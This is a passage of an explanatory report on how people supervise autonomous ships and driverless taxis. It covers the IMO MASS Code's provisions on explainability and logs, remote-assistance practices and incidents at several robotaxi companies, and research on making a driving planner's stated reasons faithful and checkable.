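The master may also want to know why the ship is turning. Under section 8.7, the people responsible should be able to understand the system's outputs and "verify system-initiated decisions, as appropriate". Under section 16.4.2, the navigation system should make its information and all its analysis accessible "as necessary". Together they support a display that shows the crossing vessel, its bearing and the predicted passing distance. Neither section specifies who decides what is appropriate or necessary, or whether the master should see the analysis before the turn or be able to look it up afterwards.

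Section 10.4 says that software should be transparent and explainable for "all decision-making processes". It describes the result as relevant personnel having an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, supported by auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A good manual and a training course could meet much of that description. They would teach the master how the system generally decides to give way, but not why it made a particular turn.

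Section 10.7 is the provision most relevant to checking whether a stated reason is true of the scene. Under it, operators should receive "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information". A message that a vessel is crossing when it is at anchor would not be accurate, but a master on shore may have only the system's own sensors to check it against. The code addresses this problem in its chapter on fire, where the means of detecting a fire should be independent of the means of confirming it. The navigation chapter has no equivalent provision for other ships.

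The code has no provision for testing whether a stated reason is faithful. A message that names a real crossing vessel as the reason for a turn would count as accurate and unambiguous even if the vessel did not affect the turn. Annex 1 lists what a developer's verification and validation plan should consider, including incorrect and unexpected inputs, the system's reaction to faults, and its fallback states, but it does not mention explanations. The code does recommend simulation before full-scale tests, and a simulator could easily run the same encounter with and without the crossing vessel to see whether the ship still turns. A flag state may ask for more evidence than the code lists, so it could request this test now.

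Under section 9.10 of the code, the ship's logs should have enough detail to restore a complete record of its operations, including automated decision-making where applicable. Operators have to keep the data for at least 30 days and give them to the flag state and marine investigators on request. A remote operations centre should also keep the information it sends and receives in tamper-proof storage. After an incident, investigators could therefore compare the message that reached the master with the record of how the system decided.

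It is less certain that they could also replay the decision. To delete the crossing vessel and run the encounter again, they would need the original sensor data, the settings and the same version of the software. The section on logs doesn't specifically mention any of these, and a complete record of what the system decided is not always enough to reproduce the decision. The 30-day minimum may also be too short to catch an unfaithful explanation, which can accompany many correct turns before anyone becomes suspicious.

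A draft of the navigation chapter was more specific about records and included provisions for the ship to store the times at which it operated in a degraded state or carried out a fallback response. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), by Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, proposed removing these provisions because the general section on data logging already covered the matter. (IACS is the international association of classification societies, which inspect and certify ships.) The paper also suggested, for discussion, that port and coastal states be able to request the logs too. The adopted navigation chapter omits the provisions on storing those times, and the adopted section on logs does not name port and coastal states. Under the code, a coastal state can therefore obtain the data if it is investigating an accident, but not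 simply because the ship was in its waters.

### Goals instead of specifications

Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "as necessary" are partly a result of IMO's choice to use goal-based rules, which state what a system has to achieve and leave the method to the designer. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* describes parts I and II of the code as prescriptive and part III as goal-based, but the provisions don't always match those labels. The open-ended duties to make decisions verifiable and software explainable are in part II, while the lock on unapproved voyage plans, one of the most concrete provisions in the code, is in part III.

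The main argument for goal-based wording is that autonomous ships vary so much. IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, by Liam Talbot, co-chair of the marine engineering institute's group on autonomous ships, points out that they range from small survey vessels to large remotely operated ships, and that the technology is changing too fast for rules built around particular solutions. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis adds that owners will introduce autonomy one function at a time, and that a voluntary code lets safety rules mature through experience. Flag states and classification societies will continue to assess projects case by case. Kasimatis writes for DNV, which has its own frameworks for such assessments and so has a commercial interest in this approach.

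Detailed rules could also come too early. Researchers have not yet shown which display best helps navigators catch a faulty plan, so a 2026 rule requiring every ship to show its reasons in a fixed format might have made a mediocre design compulsory for decades.

But a master cannot rely on a duty that each flag state interprets differently. Talbot supports the goal-based approach but warns that engineers will have considerable work to do to prove that a system meets a requirement in the code. If every operator, supplier, classification society and regulator interprets the code independently, the industry could end up with many incompatible interpretations. One ship could then show supervisors its avoidance track two minutes ahead while another shows them a status light, and both could hold the same certificate. Talbot proposes tracing each requirement from its intent to the functions that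 fulfil it, the evidence that supports the claim, and the people who provide and accept that evidence.

The objection is strongest when a designer gains by choosing the weaker reading. A ship that runs aground costs its owner money, so the owner has a reason to meet the goal of safe navigation even without detailed instructions. An unfaithful explanation may cause the designer no loss for years and may even reassure the customer. Without dictating the technology, a more specific rule could require the system to disclose any planned change of course or speed as soon as it decides on one, and require developers to test the system's stated reasons by removing the facts they cite from its input. Both requirements would apply equally to a conventional planner and a neural network.

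### The timetable to a mandatory code

IMO intends to replace the voluntary code with a binding one, on the schedule set out in its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). In 2028, it is due to work on the mandatory text and consider a new SOLAS chapter to give it legal force. IMO expects to adopt the text by 1 July 2030, and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032. At the May session, several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group that drafted the code acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, though it may revisit that target.

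In the meantime, governments and companies are supposed to report what they learn from using the code, in what IMO calls an experience-building phase. Shipping Australia's *IMO’s autonomous ship code* compares this to a stress test and notes that nobody has yet tested how the code performs in real operations. The phase has no framework yet. According to IMO's report on the May session, the working group ran out of time to discuss one, and the committee passed the task to its next session.

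That session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 and has not taken place as of early December (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)*, 2026). The committee has agreed in principle to re-establish the working group at the session. The group's draft instructions are to develop the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository, and to prepare requests to the specialist bodies that will review the code. The group is also due to consider Saudi Arabia's proposal to add provisions on the interaction between humans and automation, which the committee left out of the voluntary code and deferred to the experience-building phase.

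The template will affect what the drafters of the mandatory code can learn about supervision. They would learn little about it from reports of collisions and groundings alone, because a ship can complete hundreds of safe manoeuvres that its master did not understand. If the template also had fields for the time between each alert and the manoeuvre, the number of false alarms, and the reasons for each override, the drafters could see how often a master had a realistic chance to check a decision before the ship acted.

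## Remote assistants for driverless taxis

The people who supervise driverless taxis usually handle one question at a time, whereas the master of an autonomous ship is responsible for one vessel for a whole voyage. A car sends a question, an assistant answers it within seconds, and the next question may come from a car in another city. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this arrangement, called remote assistance, to phoning a friend. More detail came out in 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts published letters from seven developers of driverless vehicles replying to 14 questions he had sent them. The letters came from Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

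### One request, step by step

At Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, the car contacts remote assistants, and nobody watches the cars to spot trouble. According to Waymo's letter, the driving software sends a request when more context might help in an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed alone. The request goes to an available assistant certified for that type of question.

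The assistant receives a specific question and can look at live pictures from the car's exterior cameras. Zoox's assistants can also see what the software intends to do, and a Motional car stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan. Seeing the plan lets an assistant judge whether it is acceptable, rather than only check a fact about the scene.

A remote assistant may answer with a yes or no, a report on whether the cabin is clean, or a path around an obstacle. Motional's assistants can approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's assistants can approve a manoeuvre that would take the car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

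The car makes the final decision. It stays in control while it waits for a remote assistant to answer, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone does. If an answer arrives, the software compares it with what the sensors now detect, and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car did not take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the assistant proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

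The assistant then returns to a pool to wait for the next request. Waymo logs all exchanges and audits them regularly, but the assistant is not routinely required to check that the car carries out the advice correctly. If no assistant responds, the vehicle has to handle the situation itself. An Aurora truck, for instance, would pull off the freeway.

### Operators who drive the car

Tesla's operators can give advice too, and can change the car's path or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla's reason is that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. This is a real benefit if the car is blocking a junction.

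Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo has used this tool only in training.

The car may still reject an assistant's bad advice. There is less protection against the mistakes of an operator who is driving remotely, because the operator is producing the movement instead of checking it. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes that Tesla reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

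| Date | Why the operator took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | An employee in the car asked for help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | The car was stuck in a dead-end street | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

All three happened within Tesla's speed limit, which makes a crash less severe but does not help an operator see a stump in the grass. Delay is another problem. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Markey's office on the seven companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 9 mph, a car travels about four feet in that time. Tesla did not disclose its delay.

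Every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek observes, because the reports cover only crashes. They don't show how many cars Tesla's operators have moved safely.

Markey's office also criticises Waymo for communication delays, because about half its assistants work in the Philippines. A message takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between them and a car, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. The delay matters much less for advice than for driving, because the car keeps control throughout and the exchange takes seconds, most of which the assistant presumably spends looking and deciding.

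Waymo's remote assistants do not steer, but one word from them can determine whether a car moves. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, considers them drivers "in a very real sense" (*Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*). *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) argues for treating the partnership between people and cars as normal.

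### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, and the car stopped, as Texas law requires. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. There was no crash. Four human drivers passed the bus while the car was waiting, and another followed the car past it.

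All seven companies had said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Markey's office argues that this incident casts doubt on those assurances. Whether a car can ignore such advice probably depends on the type of question. It can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors have detected the cyclist. In Austin, the car was requesting the fact that would have made it unsafe to proceed, so it may have had no firm evidence for overruling the answer.

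Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the car had been stationary and the stop arms were still out when it drove off. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report will probably take 12 to 24 months.

If an assistant wrongly says that the school bus's signals are on, the car waits unnecessarily, but if the assistant wrongly says that they are off, the car may drive through a group of children. A developer could therefore let the car act on one assistant's answer that the signals are on, but require a second assistant to confirm that they are off. The car could also show its plan, because an assistant who has to approve "pass the school bus" might look more carefully than one who is only identifying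 a vehicle.

### Forty-three cars each

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the size of the operation on 17 February 2026 as about 70 assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars:

3,000 cars / 70 assistants ≈ 43 cars per assistant

An assistant who looked at 43 cars in turn could give each one 1.4 seconds a minute. Some of the cars are parked or charging at any moment, but even half as many would be too many to follow closely. Waymo's system works because assistants don't try to watch the cars, which also spares them the long, quiet monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain.

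The ratio works only if cars need help at different times. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars. Walford does not say how many were waiting for an assistant, but if all had sent a request at once, a staff of 70 would have had about 23 requests each.

The main drawback of this arrangement is that the car's software chooses what a person checks. As a made-up example, suppose a fleet makes 10,000 decisions and sends a request whenever the software is unsure.

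| | Software unsure, car sends a request | Software confident, no request |
|---|---|---|
| Would be right without help | 80 | 9,890 |
| Would be wrong without help | 20 | 10 |

If assistants answer 95 percent of requests correctly and the cars follow every answer, they correct 19 of the 20 mistakes in the first column. They also turn 4 of the 80 right decisions into wrong ones, as may have happened in Austin. The total number of mistakes falls from 30 to 15, but 10 of those 15 are confident mistakes that no assistant saw, so an audit of the assistants' work would not reveal them.

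Waymo reduces this problem somewhat by having cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, but the software still selects which of those cases to send. Random checks would not depend on that selection, but they are inefficient when mistakes are rare. In the example, an auditor who replayed 99 of the confident decisions would have only about a one in ten chance of finding a mistake.

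### A confident mistake in San Francisco

The best-documented case of a confident mistake is the accident of 2 October 2023 involving Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from the investigators' reports. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath. It began moving again 0.05 seconds later and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, coming to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

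In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Cruise told NHTSA that the car moved because its software had "inaccurately characterized" the collision as a lateral one and commanded the car to pull over out of traffic. A message such as "side collision, pulling over" would have accurately described the software's decision and matched the car's movement. But it would have been wrong about the collision, and the plan was dangerous.

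Cruise's remote assistants had better information than the software acted on, but they got it too late. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators, quotes notes from Cruise's interviews with its assistants. One had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and said the bumps were audible. Another had seen that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Neither assistant spoke to Quinn Emanuel, so these accounts are second-hand. According to Koopman's timeline, the assistants connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

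Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least an override from the remote centre before it moved again. No assistant could have intervened in the twentieth of a second between the stop and the restart. Waymo designs its collision alerts to reach an operator in about a tenth of a second, twice as long as that gap. A person can check such a decision only if the car waits. Waiting is also risky, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but that risk is easier to accept when someone may be under the car. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was.

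In a more recent collision, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old who had run into the road from between stopped cars. The child had minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car came to rest in its lane almost immediately. An assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. This time a person was involved before the car moved again, but that does not seem to be a general rule. Waymo says in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision "with or without" an operator's confirmation that one occurred, so the safety of that movement still depends on the software's own assessment.

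### Watching every car instead

Companies could catch some confident mistakes by having people watch the cars continuously, as long as each person had few enough cars to follow. Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested this kind of monitoring in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* Twenty-four people each supervised simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars, for 15 minutes per fleet. The screen showed a video from each car, and participants had to spot cars that had become stuck and pass them to another operator.

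Cars stopped often, usually for about 20 seconds, at traffic lights, in congestion or to let passengers out. About once every ten minutes, each car made a longer, more troubling stop, averaging 51 seconds, in which it might request help, stay put after the light turned green, or give no reason for stopping. Next to each video, participants saw a timer and a short message such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". The video's border was green while the car was moving, amber after ten seconds at a standstill, and red if the car could not determine whether it could continue. Participants had learned that amber meant the stop was probably temporary.

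To test the amber alert, Bogg and Birrell withheld it during one long stop at the end of each session. Participants intervened more often without the alert, both when the car needed help (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002), although the researchers had expected them to miss more cars that needed help. The alert therefore reduced both necessary and unnecessary interventions.

Bogg and Birrell argue that people feel pressure to act when a car sits still, and that the alert relieves this pressure by giving the impression that the car is aware of its situation. The rest of the data fit this account. The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average, and participants received no progress reports during that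 time. Some participants suggested adding a camera inside the car or more messages.

The study's design allows other explanations. The stops without an alert always came last, so participants may have been more impatient or more practised by then. They were also used to seeing the border change, so they may have thought there was a fault when it didn't. An unnecessary intervention had no real consequences in the study, whereas a company would have to pay an operator to deal with it.

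The cars' messages influenced participants most. Participants helped 92 percent of the time when a car asked for help, and left it alone 94 percent of the time when it did not. Most of the cars that did not ask needed no help, so the second figure is not an error rate. But it suggests that even people who could see every car relied heavily on the cars' own reports, so continuous monitoring may be a less independent check than it appears.

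Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when it is uncertain. This would help with cars that can detect their own uncertainty, but the Cruise car would have confirmed that it was pulling over after a side collision. The experiment tested whether people notice stationary cars that need help, but not whether they notice a moving car making a mistake. Its largest fleet had nine cars, about a fifth as many as Waymo has per assistant.

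### How often do the cars need help?

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles used remote assistance, and in what proportion of sessions a person's input changed the driving plan. None of the seven gave either figure. Their reasons varied:

- Waymo called the data a trade secret that would show competitors its engineering progress. It added that the raw number of requests says little about performance, because the car resolves most of them before anyone answers.
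- May Mobility said that its rate changes quickly and that companies have no standard way of counting, so the numbers could mislead.
- Tesla cited trade secrets, and Nuro cited security and privacy as well as proprietary information.
- Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and Zoox did not address it.

Motional came closest to an answer. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. Without the totals, these percentages do not show whether its cars need help more often or less often than in 2022.

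Markey's office replied that the public needs the figures to judge how autonomous the cars are. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired that companies have an incentive to hide the figures "because then it would make it clear how not-capable these systems really are", as Futurism reports.

Waymo has a point about the raw number of requests. A cautious car may send many that it does not strictly need, and a developer under pressure to reduce the count could make the software send fewer, which would leave more confident mistakes unchecked. Markey's second question largely avoids this problem because it concerns only sessions in which a person changed the plan. The most useful figures for judging supervision would be how often assistants gave wrong answers and how often the cars rejected those answers.

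Waymo's staffing figures don't show how often assistants answer its cars either. The cars together drive about four million miles a week, or roughly 23,800 miles an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without a pause could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The actual rate could be anywhere below that, from several answers per trip to almost none.

In its March 2026 report, Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. The office announced that he would soon introduce a bill with "robust reporting requirements" and rules on delay and on assistants' qualifications and location. A federal order already requires the companies to report crashes to NHTSA, but how useful those reports are depends on what a company includes. Until May 2026, Tesla withheld its written account of every crash. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash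 report* (2026) reproduces Tesla's report on the January collision with the barricade, which lists the type of driver or operator as "None", so only the written account shows that someone was driving remotely. Tesla also did not answer Markey's question about crashes in which remote assistance played a part in its late-March letter to him, although two had happened by then.

Crash reports also leave out mistakes that cause no crash, such as when the car passed the school bus in January. Investigators had been following such incidents in Austin, where the school district reports them, and the bus had cameras that film passing vehicles.

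## Explanations taken from a car's own planner

People learned only after the Cruise accident that the car's software had misread the collision. Engineers might catch such errors during testing if they could see what a planner is responding to as it drives. That information has to come from the computation that chooses the path, not from a separate program that describes the traffic. Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional rebuilt the last stage of a learned planner so that it bases its choices on a few named concepts. A group at the University of Edinburgh reruns a planner on altered versions of the same scene to find what changes its decision.

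### Putting names inside a planner

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, started with a neural network that had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It takes in a list of detected objects and chooses a path in four steps:

1. A generator proposes 146 candidate trajectories.
2. An encoder turns the scene into a string of numbers.
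3. Another encoder combines the scene with each candidate i to give a further string of numbers, z_i.
4. A reward layer R turns z_i into a score for how closely the candidate resembles human driving, and the car follows the candidate with the highest score.

A person cannot read the numbers in z_i. The researchers' method, CW-Net (short for concept-wrapper network), replaces the last step with two new layers. A classifier C converts z_i into values for eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and a new reward layer R′ computes the score from those values alone:

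original planner: score_i = R(z_i)

CW-Net: score_i = R′(C(z_i))

The dashboard shows the concept values for the winning candidate as percentages. Kenny and colleagues left the rest of the network unchanged and trained the new layers jointly, the classifier to match the labels attached to recorded driving scenes and the reward layer to pick the trajectory that the original planner would have picked. In simulation, CW-Net's driving performance differed from the original's by less than 1 percent. The original planner was an experimental prototype, which the researchers chose partly because it was likely to behave in surprising ways. The prototype caused a collision in about one in five simulated runs that began from a standstill.

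Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful" because the reward layer receives only the concept values. This is a good argument that those values determine the choice between candidates, but it does not guarantee that they mean what their names suggest. On held-out data, the classifier found 89 percent of the scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but only 20 percent of the scenes it put in that category belonged there. For "close to another vehicle", only 10 percent did. If such inaccurate concepts can reproduce the original planner's driving almost perfectly, their values probably carry information that the names leave out. The reward layer is also a small neural network, so a driver who sees a high percentage on the dashboard does not know how much it affected the decision.

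The researchers reply that better-trained networks separate concepts more cleanly, and that a failure to separate them is informative. If a car can't distinguish red lights from green ones, engineers would want to know about that fault. This is a fair reply for a developer who has the accuracy figures, but a driver looking at one percentage can't tell whether it reveals a fault in the planner or in the label.

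Engineers could test a concept's influence directly by changing its value and watching whether the chosen trajectory changes. *Concept bottleneck models*, which are related to CW-Net, allow such changes to concept values. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes how experts can correct a mistaken concept while such a model is running, which may change its prediction. In their road tests, Kenny and colleagues changed the scene instead of the concept values.

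### What the driver learned on the road

The team installed the system in a real car and tested it on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display indicated "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on, the percentage fell and the car set off.

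This supports the display's account, but moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. The concept list that includes "close to another vehicle" has no entry for a pick-up zone, so the display could not have confirmed the driver's theory even if the theory had been right. The team also ran this test on a variant in which the original planner drives and the concept classifier runs alongside it, so the concepts have no influence on the car. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this variant may be less faithful, though they cite evidence that explanations of this type are often faithful.

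Elsewhere the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed a peak in "approaching stopped vehicle" just before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place with nearly the same pattern of speed and concept values. Because only the cone changed, this test is cleaner, and it rules out the cone as the cause. The design of the network makes the falsely detected vehicle a credible cause. The explanation was wrong about the road but still useful, because a driver who could see that the road was empty learned that the planner was responding to something that wasn't there.

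In the test with a cyclist, the car stopped safely every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent. The driver gradually became more cautious and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the car had detected the cyclist, but its planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. Separate rule-based safety software had overruled the planner each time. Someone who judged the planner by the car's behaviour would have trusted it around cyclists. The driver's caution was justified, although the low reading was weak evidence by itself because the cyclist concept's precision on held-out data had rounded to zero.

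The concept layer makes only part of the decision. It ranks the candidates that the generator supplies, and the safety rules can overrule its choice. Explaining the planner therefore did not explain why the car stopped in the cyclist test. In another test, the car braked for no visible reason while the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle". Kenny and colleagues later found that a generator failure, rather than the displayed concept, had caused the braking.

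They left that case out of the main results of an online study with 120 people. Participants watched videos of the events and rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken explanation on a scale from 1 to 7. Half saw what the concept display had shown, and half read only that the car had learned from human experts. Average agreement was 3.37 with the concept explanation and 5.46 without it.

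The omitted case also produced a significant difference in favour of the concept explanation, even though the concept had not caused the braking. The ratings therefore measure how readily people abandon the driver's explanation, not whether they adopt a correct one. Kenny and colleagues didn't ask about the new explanation directly because participants who had just read it might have agreed with it for that reason alone. They add that in the omitted case the display did eventually lead them to the faulty generator. This happened because engineers kept investigating, which a driver in traffic can't do.

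### "Why will you change lanes?"

A planner that simulates the future is another source of explanations, because it can also simulate what would have happened otherwise. The Edinburgh planner, IGP2, observes each nearby vehicle and estimates where it is going, much as the observer in Dragan and Srinivasa's model infers a robot's goal. It then simulates many possible futures, drawing the other vehicles' goals at random according to those estimates, and chooses the manoeuvres that score best on journey time, collisions, comfort and reaching the destination.

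*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that explains IGP2's decisions. In one scenario, another car, vehicle 1, cuts in ahead of the driverless car and slows down as they approach a junction. The driverless car plans to move to the left lane, and a passenger who sees this on a screen asks why.

CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and runs 100 simulations from there, some with the lane change and some without. To find the purpose of the lane change, it compares the average scores of the two groups. If the trip took 14 seconds on average with the lane change and 19 without it (these numbers are invented), and the other scores hardly differed, the main purpose would be to save time.

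To find out which of the other vehicles' actions mattered, CEMA starts its simulations from an earlier point, so that vehicle 1's behaviour can vary too. It describes each simulation with yes-or-no features, such as whether vehicle 1 is slower than the driverless car, and fits a statistical model that predicts the lane change from these features. The invented results below illustrate this for one feature.

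| | Car changes lanes | Car stays in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 slows down | 63 | 7 |
| Vehicle 1 keeps its speed | 3 | 27 |

The model, a logistic regression, gives each feature a weight. With a single feature, the weight is the difference between the logarithms of the odds in the two rows:

weight = ln(63/7) − ln(3/27) ≈ 4.4

If a van behind the car sped up in half of the simulations and the car changed lanes equally often in both halves, the van's acceleration would have a weight of zero. CEMA ranks the features by weight and puts the highest-ranked one into a sentence.

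CEMA's first explanation for the lane change was that it would shorten the time to the goal. In response to follow-up questions, it added that vehicle 1 would be slower, and then that vehicle 1 would decelerate and turn right. CEMA could also report that the car would have gone straight on if vehicle 1 had not cut in. This answer is especially useful to a supervisor because it predicts behaviour in a different situation. If the car later changes lanes with no slow vehicle ahead, the supervisor has grounds to doubt the explanation.

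The method automates something close to the cargo ship replay. It can also mislead when two possible causes occur together. If vehicle 1 slows down only when it is about to turn right, the simulations cannot show whether the slowing or the turn mattered.

CEMA also has to simulate possibilities to which the planner gave zero probability. If IGP2 gives a probability of 1 to vehicle 1 turning right, the vehicle turns right in every simulation, and there is no alternative to compare with the turn. Gyevnar and colleagues therefore add 0.1 to the probability of each possibility and rescale the total to one. Probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 become roughly 0.85, 0.08 and 0.08. The simulated futures then differ slightly from the planner's predictions, but the ranking of causes changed little when they varied the amount added.

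CEMA's explanations agreed with those of experts in four simulated scenarios. In a version of the lane-change scenario with 20 vehicles and 180 features, it still identified the main causes. Gyevnar and colleagues coded each question by hand, so the tests did not cover understanding ordinary speech. They also chose the features, which describe how vehicles move, so an explanation cannot mention a wet road or a driver waving the car through. They reply that any system of this kind needs someone to choose meaningful features, and that their method works with whichever features a designer supplies.

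### Right about the planner, wrong about the road

In another of the Edinburgh scenarios, the car turns right into a road without stopping to give way. Its explanation is that stopping would take longer and that there will be no collision, because a vehicle on its left has stopped and is turning left. The planner infers this driver's goal from the stop, which would be irrational unless the driver were waiting for oncoming traffic before turning. But if the driver had stopped to read a message and was about to drive straight on, the car would pull out into the vehicle's path, and the explanation would still accurately describe the planner's reasoning.

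A passenger can see that the vehicle has stopped but not why, so they can check only half of the reason. The experiments do not show how reliable the explanations are when the car misperceives its surroundings, because the simulator gave the planner the exact positions and speeds of the other vehicles. If the planner started with wrong information, all 100 simulations would start with it too.

Agents Lab's *Cars that Explain*, an essay by a member of the Edinburgh group, describes a similar junction and argues that explanations must not distort the causes of a system's behaviour, because that would mislead people. Even when an explanation is faithful, someone has to check the facts it gives against the road, as the safety driver did with the phantom vehicle.

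An accurate report of bad reasoning is valuable to developers because they can retrain the model to correct it. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) extracts concepts from end-to-end driving models, which learn the whole task as one system, and finds that the models' predictions often depend on learned correlations that may not reflect real causes. The paper also describes fully understanding these concepts as a largely unsolved problem.

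Omeiza's 2022 thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, makes a related distinction between audiences. It cites a thought experiment in which an empty driverless car hits a girl called Molly with no witnesses. Investigators would need a comprehensive and faithful record of what the car observed and which rules it applied. Passengers need a simpler explanation, which raises the question of what it may leave out.

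### Vague explanations

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested this with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each person took three rides of about four minutes, in varying order, while the car announced what it saw and why it acted. On one ride the announcements were vague, calling every traffic light a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle". On the other two they were specific, but the researchers planted errors in them, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist or saying a green light was off. The errors never affected the driving, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

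| Ride | Announcements with an error | Felt safety | Anxiety | Urge to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Hidden by the wording | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

The ratings are averages on seven-point scales. Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the others. Their urge to take over was significantly stronger on that ride than on the vague one, but not significantly stronger than on the specific ride with few errors. Feelings of safety did not differ significantly between the vague and specific announcements. The abstract of the 2024 version says that the vague announcements lowered feelings of safety, which this comparison doesn't support. *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), the published version,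 says only that they did not make passengers feel safer.

The similar safety ratings on the first two rides are worrying for supervision. "Stopping because of the traffic sign" is true whether the car has recognised a red light or thinks the light is off. A car that misidentified half of what it saw would make the same vague announcements as one that made hardly any mistakes, so passengers could feel equally safe in both. One participant said of the vague ride that "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings", but the vague wording had left out the evidence that might have shown otherwise.

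Omeiza and colleagues recommend adapting explanations to the listener. Details about errors can help a remote operator decide when to intervene and help a developer improve the sensors, but they may only make a passenger with no controls anxious. This approach is reasonable as long as the details reach someone who can act on them. Small errors may not trouble passengers much anyway, since *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that errors with no consequences for the driving had no significant effect on them.

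### Wrong explanations of good driving

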